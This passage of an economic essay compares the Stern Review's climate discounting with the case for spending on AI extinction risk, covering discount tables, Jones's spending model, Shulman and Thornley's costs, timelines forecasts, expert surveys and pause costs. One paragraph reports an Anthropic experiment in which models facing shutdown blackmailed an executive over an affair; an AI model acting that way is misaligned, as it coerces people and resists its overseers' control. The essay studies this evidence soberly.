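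The opposition's attitude mattered more. David Cameron demanded a climate law before the British government had agreed to one, so ministers who acted had little to fear from him. In Australia, Abbott became opposition leader by opposing one. The economic evidence was similar in the two countries, and the party-room vote that made Abbott leader probably affected Australian policy more than Garnaut's modelling did.

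British MPs were also voting on something less painful than Australia's carbon price, which had a starting date. The Climate Change Act set a distant target and left later ministers to choose the taxes, subsidies and rules. The costs of British policy reached households gradually, through energy bills that also rose and fell for many other reasons.

However, hiding the costs of climate policy is not enough to make it last. In 2022 the Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which offered hundreds of billions of dollars in clean energy subsidies without a general carbon price. No Republican voted for it, and in July 2025 a Republican Congress ended many of the subsidies early, although much of the money had gone to Republican districts. British politicians were no more willing to impose visible costs, even while their parties still agreed on the target. They froze the tax on petrol and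 diesel for more than a decade from 2011.

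## Why discounting matters less for AI risk expected soon

Economists argued over the Review's discount rate because most of the climate damage lay a century or more away. Some AI researchers fear that advanced AI could kill most or all of humanity within a decade or two. If they are right about the timing, Stern and Nordhaus could apply their different discount rates and still give this danger similar weight.

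### Ten years compared with a hundred

At a discount rate r, a loss t years away has a weight of e^(−rt). The table compares the Review's rate of 1.4 per cent with the 6 per cent that follows from Weitzman's "trio of twos".

| Years until the loss | Weight at 1.4% | Weight at 6% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 1.6 |
| 25 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 100 |

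The ratio between the values that a low and a high discount rate give to the same future loss doubles with about every 15 years of delay. The choice of rate can therefore decide whether early action is worthwhile when the loss is a century away, but when it is a decade away the rate matters less than whether the chance of disaster is 1 or 2 per cent.

Both rates assume that incomes grow by 2 per cent a year or less. If AI raised growth to 10 per cent, the Ramsey equation would give a discount rate of about 10 per cent with Stern's values and 22 per cent with the trio of twos. A money loss in ten years would then count 3.3 times as much at the lower rate as at the higher one. For lost lives, the growth term largely drops out, as it did in Weitzman's calculation, leaving δ. A death ten years away keeps 99 per cent of its weight if δ is 0.1 per cent and 74 per cent if δ is 3 per cent.

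### Jones's model of spending on AI safety

A danger expected soon also threatens the people who would pay to prevent it, so the case for paying need not depend on what one generation owes another. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, builds a model on this basis in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the value of a statistical life that American regulators use, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over the 10 or 20 years before the danger arrives, that is 5 to 10 per cent of income a year. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 per cent.

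The $100,000 is the most that people would pay to remove the risk completely. How much they should spend depends on how much risk the money removes. In a slightly rearranged form, Jones's formula is

risk = p × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(sT)]

Here p is the risk if nobody spends anything on safety, T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and s is the share of GDP that people spend on safety each year until then. Spending can remove at most a share φ of the risk. Spending one year's GDP would remove a share ξ of that removable part.

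| | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending, p | 1% | 0–2% |
| Removable share, φ | 50% | 0–100% |
| Effect of one year's GDP, ξ | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger, T | 10 | 5–20 |

In Jones's model, people spend more on reducing the risk until the welfare lost by spending the last dollar equals the expected value of the lives it saves. Jones sets η at 2, discounts the value of future life by 1 per cent a year and gives no weight to future generations. On the baseline settings, spending a year's entire GDP would lower the risk from 1 to 0.75 per cent.

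Jones finds that the best level of spending to reduce AI risk is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year in the baseline case, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. The best level falls to 8.3 per cent if the initial risk is only 0.5 per cent, and to 5.9 per cent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. Across 10 million runs with randomly drawn parameters, the best level averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in 65.1 per cent of runs.

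In another 33.1 per cent of the runs, the best amount to spend was zero. The first dollar removes more risk than any later one, so if it isn't worth spending, no later dollar is either. Jones's approximate test is to multiply ξ by T and by what people would pay to remove the removable part of the risk, measured in years of GDP. If the result is below 1, the best amount to spend is zero. In the baseline case the result is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. It falls to 0.3 if the risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and it also falls below 1 if spending is a fifth as effective as in the baseline.

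### A ten-year bill counted as one year

The baseline result is inconsistent with Jones's own value for a life. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000.

The likely cause is a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft. The equations measure the value of life in years of consumption but count ten years of spending as one, which understates the cost of safety tenfold. Counting the full cost removes T from the test. The baseline result is then 0.3, and the best level of spending is zero.

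With the full cost counted and the other baseline settings unchanged, spending is worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent. People should spend 8.3 per cent of GDP a year if the risk is 5 per cent, and 15.8 per cent if it is 10 per cent. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. But by a rough recalculation, only about one in six of his simulated runs would justify any spending. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios. The draft does not support that conclusion for risks of 0 to 2 per cent.

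His model does support the narrower point about discounting. With a 10 per cent risk and the full cost counted, the best level of spending is 16.8 per cent of GDP if δ is 0.1 per cent and 15.3 per cent if δ is 1.5 per cent. The same change in δ cut the Review's damage estimates by about 70 per cent. Even at 6 per cent a year, the best level is 10.6 per cent of GDP. How well the spending works matters far more. If spending a year's GDP would remove only 20 per cent of the removable risk, instead of 50 per cent, the best level falls to 7.2 per cent of GDP, and if it would remove only 10 per cent, the best level is zero.

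### The same test for catastrophes in general

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make a similar argument about the combined risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Relying mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance of one at 17 per cent over the next century, or about 1.85 per cent per decade. On these figures, the average American has roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

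Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a set of measures for the US government, including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

That reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and the benefit comes ten years later. Discounted at 7 per cent a year, the benefit is worth $646 billion, so the measures pass a cost-benefit test. They still pass if we count only benefits to Americans already alive, which are worth about $517 billion.

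The measures would pass a cost-benefit test at any discount rate up to about 12 per cent. If the same lives were at stake a century from now, and their money value stayed the same, the benefit would be worth only $1.5 billion at 7 per cent and $316 billion at Stern's 1.4 per cent. Both figures are less than the cost.

The 0.1-point reduction in risk is the weakest number. Shulman and Thornley imagine a huge set of worlds like this one and judge that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in a thousand. They call that a low bar, but they have no measurement to support it. Jones's baseline formula, which also has no measurement behind it, implies that $400 billion would cut a 1 per cent risk by only about 0.005 points, a twentieth as much.

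AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, so a smaller reduction in risk would justify spending on them alone. On the same cautious assumptions, the benefits cover that cost if the spending lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Justifying billions of dollars of spending therefore takes much less evidence than justifying several per cent of GDP.

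### When the danger might arrive

All of this depends on the danger being near. Forecasters disagree about when AI will match human experts in all areas, and a catastrophe might come later than that or not at all.

Some of the forecasts with the nearest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress at about twice its historical rate.

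Larger panels expect a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. Respondents estimated when AI would outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The median date for superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, was 2047.

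Forecasts of early dates can change quickly. Eli Lifland's median date for AI as capable as top human experts moved later during 2025, and in January 2026 it was January 2035, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Forecasts of later dates may underestimate the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts had underestimated it by less. That is a reason to give the later dates less weight, though a good forecasting record over 18 months is weak evidence of accuracy about 2050.

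Discounting at 1.4 per cent rather than 6 per cent raises the weight given to a loss in 2028 by only about a tenth. It multiplies the weight by three for a loss in 2050, by six for 2065 and by thirty for 2100. Averaged over the experts' range of dates, the ratio is a little over 2, because the early dates contribute most of the total at either rate. The choice of discount rate therefore matters much less than it did in the Review, even on the slower panel's forecasts. But for someone who thinks the danger is a century away, the disagreement between Stern and Nordhaus over the rate still matters a great deal.

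### Counting the whole future

Discounting also matters again, even for a near catastrophe, if the loss includes everyone who would have lived afterwards. Suppose everyone dies ten years from now. People alive today might otherwise have lived for 30 years beyond that date, and humanity might have continued indefinitely with the same population. The table shows the years of life lost per person, discounted at δ.

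| δ (% a year) | People alive today | Everyone who would have lived |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 990 |
| 1.5 | 21 | 57 |
| 3.0 | 15 | 25 |

Raising δ from 0.1 to 3 per cent halves the loss to people alive today but divides the loss to humanity as a whole by 40. Jones avoids much of this sensitivity by including future generations only in a variant of his model. There he assumes that they are equal in number to people alive now and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This raises his answer from 15.8 per cent of GDP in the baseline to 29.5 per cent. The increase depends little on his discount rate, because he chose the number of future people directly.

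Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out of their case for political reasons. Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's distant future, often argue that future generations never existing would be an overwhelming loss. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument "overshoots". It would justify extreme sacrifices, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, for tiny reductions in risk. No democratic government could sustain such a policy, and they think governments could achieve almost as much safety by following ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Dasgupta made a similar complaint about the saving rate that Stern's values implied.

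### Benefits that come late

Slowing AI down to make it safer could also delay its benefits, many of which would grow over decades. Jones studied this trade-off in an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), in which AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. He found that the gains could be worth a one-in-three chance of extinction if η is 1, but only a much smaller chance if η is 2 or more.

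A simplified version of the choice shows how discounting affects it. Suppose AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year forever, and that a year of life is worth 4.5 times a year's consumption, which is roughly what valuing 40 remaining years of life at $10 million implies. With η at 1, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 0.08 ÷ (4.5δ + 0.10), with δ as a decimal. The table also gives results for an η of 2.

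| δ (% a year) | Acceptable risk, η = 1 | Acceptable risk, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77% | 0.7% |
| 1.0 | 55% | 4.5% |
| 3.0 | 34% | 7.0% |

A low δ makes the planner accept more risk when η is 1 and less when η is 2. When η is 1, each doubling of income adds as much welfare as the last, so a planner who cares about the distant future will take a large risk for the chance of centuries of fast growth. When η is 2, extra income soon adds almost no welfare, so the same planner mainly wants people to survive. An economist who applied Stern's values of both δ and η to AI would therefore accept a very large risk, although the same values led Stern to favour caution about the climate.

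Medical benefits could come sooner. Jones told SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, that if AI halved death rates, the acceptable risk would rise from 4 per cent to 25 per cent or more. People would be trading one cause of death for another within their own lives, so the discount rate affects that result less.

Benefits that arrive late can also strengthen the case for safety. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, assume that advanced AI will arrive whatever governments do and could raise growth to 30 per cent a year. With a discount rate of 3 per cent and an η of 1.5, they find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a catastrophe, even if its probability is about 1 per cent. The figure is so high partly because a catastrophe would also wipe out the gains from faster growth. It is the most society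 should pay for complete safety, so it isn't a recommended budget for research that might fail.

### What a high extinction risk does to Stern's δ

Stern's δ stood for the chance of extinction from causes unconnected with the climate, and AI is one such cause. If AI created a lasting extinction risk of 1 per cent a year, humanity's chance of surviving a century would be 0.99^100, or 37 per cent, instead of about 90 per cent. By Stern's reasoning, a climate benefit a century away would have 37 per cent of its full weight. The years after 2200, which accounted for about 82 per cent of the weight in the Review's calculation, would account for about 14 per cent.

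The Treasury's manual already included an allowance of this size for catastrophic risk, 1 per cent a year, which Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020) shows as a separate term from δ. The allowance covers events that only destroy a project's benefits as well as human extinction, so it was never a forecast that humanity would probably die out. If it covered extinction alone, it would also imply a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century.

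A lasting risk of 1 per cent a year is also a stronger assumption than it sounds. Shulman and Thornley's 17 per cent chance of global catastrophe over a century is equivalent to about 0.19 per cent a year, and some of those catastrophes would leave survivors. The danger from AI might instead be concentrated in a few years. If humanity faces a 10 per cent chance of extinction over the next decade and then returns to Stern's 0.1 per cent a year, it has about an 82 per cent chance of surviving the century. All climate benefits after that decade would lose about a tenth of their value, lowering the Review's central loss of 11 per cent to about 10 per cent.

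A government can treat AI risk as fixed when deciding whether to build a wind farm, but not when setting AI policy. Halving a lasting risk of 1 per cent a year would raise the weight of a climate benefit in 100 years' time from 37 to 61 per cent. Making AI safer therefore increases the value of protecting the climate. Likewise, preventing an AI catastrophe saves less of the distant future if other dangers stay high. With a lasting risk of 1 per cent a year from other causes, humanity can expect to survive about another 100 years, compared with 1,000 at Stern's rate. This shorter expected future weakens the longtermist case for AI safety far more than the case based on people already alive.

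## Probability, cost and evidence in the economic case on AI risk

Andrew Leigh, an economist and an assistant minister in Australia's Treasury portfolio, gave a lecture in May 2026 on how economists should treat the risk of human extinction, with AI as his first example. *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the text of the lecture, multiplies each year's wellbeing by 1 while humanity survives and by 0 afterwards, then adds up the years to measure welfare. A recession lowers wellbeing for a few years, but extinction reduces it to zero in every later year.

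Leigh argues that the chance of extinction rises with a society's dangerous capability and falls with its capacity for defence. Companies profit from more capable AI, while most of the benefit of making it safer goes to rivals, other countries and later generations. Markets therefore produce too much capability and too little defence, much as they produce too many emissions. But Stern also estimated how much damage to expect and what it would cost to avoid. Leigh relied on other people's figures for the expected damage and gave none for the cost of avoiding it.

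### Asking experts for a probability

Stern's team took its range for warming from published studies, which scientists could test against measured temperatures. Nobody has a comparable record for AI that might kill or disempower humanity, so estimates of that risk come from asking people.

Leigh's main source is a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. He dates it to 2025, when it was published, but the researchers answered in 2023, as its lead author, Katja Grace, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts more recently, in May and June 2026, for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* quotes the forecasting website Metaculus, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of a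 Harvard audience.

| Who answered | Outcome | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| MIT's experts | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm by 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |
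| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 because of AI | About 3% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Extinction or severe disempowerment | About 50% |

The outcomes differ too much for anyone to average the answers. A loss can count as catastrophic in the MIT study even if it is less than half the cost of natural disasters in 2025. The Harvard figure mostly reflects self-selection, because people chose whether to attend.

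Critics of the 2023 survey suspect a similar bias, because only 15 per cent of the researchers Grace contacted took part. She replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5 per cent. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it also means that part of the result comes from people who had hardly considered the question. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, likewise found that many skilled AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety.

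The format of a question can greatly change the probability people give. In a test the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, members of the public put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent when asked for a percentage. When asked for a "1 in X" chance, they gave a median about 750,000 times smaller. Experts may be more consistent, but few people have practice distinguishing a 1 in 20 chance from a 1 in 2,000 chance.

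Past accuracy hasn't settled the disagreement either. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at about 0.4 per cent. By mid-2025, 38 shorter-term questions had resolved, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on them.

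The median answer to one version of the 2023 survey question was 5 per cent, but the mean was 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. A planner who averages over possible outcomes, as Stern did, and trusts every respondent equally should use the mean.

The Stern Review had better evidence for warming than there is for AI extinction, but its evidence for catastrophe was not much better. Its formula for abrupt harm was a guess, as its makers acknowledged. Stern could leave catastrophe out and still report large losses from gradual damage, whereas the case on AI extinction has no other losses to fall back on.

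Estimates of AI risk are too uncertain to settle whether governments should spend several per cent of GDP on safety, but they are good enough to support a much smaller budget. If AI progress is rapid, the 2026 panel expects a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030 and 5 per cent by 2050. A straight line between the two gives roughly 2 per cent by 2036. When Jones's model counts all ten years of spending, it justifies a safety budget only if the risk is at least about 2.4 per cent. The panel's figure falls just short of that threshold if the catastrophe kills everyone, and far short if it kills a tenth of humanity. The $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley discuss would need to lower the risk by only about 1 in 65,000 to be worthwhile.

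### What safety would cost

No estimate of the cost of reducing AI risk has the standing that Stern's 1 per cent of GDP had in 2006, partly because people disagree about what the money should buy. The post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) puts worldwide spending on safety research at just over $100 million in 2024, or about a dollar for every million dollars of world output, but gives no source for the spending figure. A commenter objected that some charities save a life for about $5,000, whereas Jones values one at $10 million. The objection matters to a donor choosing between causes, but less to a government that already uses the $10 million figure for road safety.

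Ordinary regulation also looks fairly cheap. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance and checks would add roughly €9,000 to €14,500 to the cost of a high-risk system worth €170,000. But those rules mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit, and the estimate doesn't show what it would cost to prevent a catastrophe.

Safety would cost far more if it meant doing without the most capable AI. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) compared an economy that uses AI only as a tool with one that lets AI agents replace workers and researchers. Over a thousand simulated runs from 2025 to 2045, growth averaged 2.0 per cent a year with tools and 5.8 per cent with agents. To be equally attractive, the tools-only economy would need 10 to 23 per cent more output, depending on how much the planner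 dislikes risk. A more cautious planner would need less, because much of the average gain from agents comes from a few runs with very large gains. The restriction would therefore cost at least ten times Stern's 1 per cent.

Sytsma assumed that the agents would be safe, so these estimates of the benefits forgone leave out any danger. With η at 0.5, the lowest value he tried, a planner should still refuse the agents if they brought more than about a 10 per cent chance of losing all output at the outset. That calculation values people only for what they produce, and only until 2045. With η at 1 or more, the formula implies that the planner should accept no chance of total loss, however small, which is the problem Pindyck found in Weitzman's theorem. The growth figures also depend on uncertain assumptions. The most important, the number of AI workers a unit of computing power can support, varies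 a thousandfold between runs, and Sytsma classes some of the others as "pure speculation".

He also calculated that getting self-replicating AI a month sooner would be worth about 5 per cent of a year's GDP, or $1.4 trillion for the United States. At $10 million a life, a month's delay would be worth its cost if it lowered every American's risk of death by about 0.04 percentage points. A year's delay would have to lower it by about half a percentage point.

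Nobody knows whether a delay would do that. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that, by pausing, spends longer exposed to the danger of the AI it already has. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company passes through later, riskier stages faster when it resumes. If researchers learn nothing during the pause, the model finds that pausing before about month 13 lowers total risk, while pausing later raises it. A pause could also do harm if danger rises more than in proportion to speed.

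*Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) estimates that a two-year international pause from 2028 would immediately cut the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by about 28 per cent. Its estimate for a one-year pause is nearly the same, presumably because the model also assumes that AI would afterwards improve only half as fast as it would without regulation. The post calls some of its assumptions "fairly arbitrary", and a fall in share prices does not measure lost output. Semafor argued that existing AI could keep driving growth during a pause, in an article on "Plan A", a proposal that includes a pause of a couple of years. In September 2026, Charlie_Guthmann wrote in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* of not having seen a great analysis of the question.

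Some of the benefits forgone are lives saved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. The same panel thinks rapid progress raises the chance of an AI catastrophe this century from 2 to 10 per cent. If a catastrophe kills at least a tenth of a world population of 10 billion, those 8 extra points amount to at least 80 million expected deaths. Saving 1.15 million people a year from the three diseases would take about 70 years to offset that. The comparison is crude because it leaves out every other medical gain, including ten more years of American life expectancy by 2100, and because a catastrophe could kill far more than a tenth of humanity.

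### Selective evidence

Pielke's best objection to the Review was that it based a global forecast of weather losses on a single study. Several claims about AI are open to a similar objection. Leigh says that expert surveys have produced figures similar to Toby Ord's one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century. But he cites a report on how many people might live in the future, and the Metaculus estimate for extinction from all causes is only 5 per cent. He also repeats Jones's spending results despite their apparent error.

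Leigh's most vivid example is an experiment by Anthropic. A model managing a company's email found that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. Most other leading models also resorted to blackmail most of the time. Anthropic's researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals. The test is good evidence that such behaviour can arise without instructions, but it does not show how often models would resort to blackmail in ordinary use.

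Opponents of regulation can also be selective. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes a writer named McGinnis, who contrasts the "certainty of substantial benefits" from AI with the lack of consensus about existential risk. There is no consensus about the size of the benefits either. Anthropic's scenarios range from 2.4 to 15.4 per cent annual growth. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle complains that few studies examine what the extra productivity would be for.

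The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest equivalent in AI to the IPCC's assessments. Governments agreed to it at Britain's AI summit in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the roughly 100 experts who write it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. It summarises research and recommends no policies. The 2025 edition reports that some experts think people losing control of AI is implausible, some think it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The IPCC attaches numbers to such terms, so that "very likely" means a chance of at least 90 per cent, but Bengio's team did not put a number on losing control. This fairly reflects the evidence, but it gives economists no probability to use in an expected-utility calculation.

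### Who might commission a review

Stern's argument carried weight with companies partly because a finance ministry had asked for it. In June 2026 the British Treasury and the science department set up the AI Economics Institute, chaired by Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), it will study "opportunities and risks under a range of scenarios". These could in principle include a catastrophe, but the topics it lists are productivity, jobs and growth. Finance ministries in the G7 group of rich democracies had received a broader report on AI and economic policy in December 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic and Financial Policymaking* (Videgaray, Aghion and colleagues, 2024).

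Calls for action divide in the same way. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and researchers, 15 of them Nobel laureates, urged governments to create policies and institutions for AI's economic impact, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026). Their concern is jobs and incomes. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 125 British lawmakers want the government to recognise superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as a threat to national and global security. Leigh joins the two subjects. He asks economists to study extinction and governments to consider how new technologies affect it, but he does not propose an official review.

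### Where the climate comparison breaks down

Sceptics have good reasons to resist the analogy with climate change. Greenhouse gases are a measured physical cause of warming, and governments can limit their concentration. Stern's guardrail approach depends on having such a quantity. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* points out that the UN climate convention also calls for cost-effective measures, which is a weaker test than weighing costs against benefits. But even that test needs a target, and for AI one candidate is a limit on the computing power used in training, though better software can make the same amount of computing more dangerous.

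Slowing AI also means giving up some of its benefits, whereas a household that switches from coal power to wind power still has electricity. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares a pause on AI today to a pause on electricity in 1880, which would have held back most other technologies. The comparison is fair about what a pause would sacrifice, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. It also applies much less to safety research and testing than to a pause.

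One country acting alone may achieve little on either climate or AI risk, but for different reasons. A country's emissions cuts help only in proportion to their size. With AI, suppose three countries each run a programme with a separate 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, for a combined risk of about 11.5 per cent. If one country stops its programme, the risk falls to about 8 per cent, a far larger effect than most countries can have on the climate. But if that country's researchers and investors move to the other two and raise the risk there to 6 per cent each, the combined risk returns to roughly its original level.

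Australia has no leading AI company to restrain, so it can't make even that first cut. Leigh suggested that it become excellent at something narrower, such as cyber security, biosecurity or testing AI systems, and share the results with other governments.
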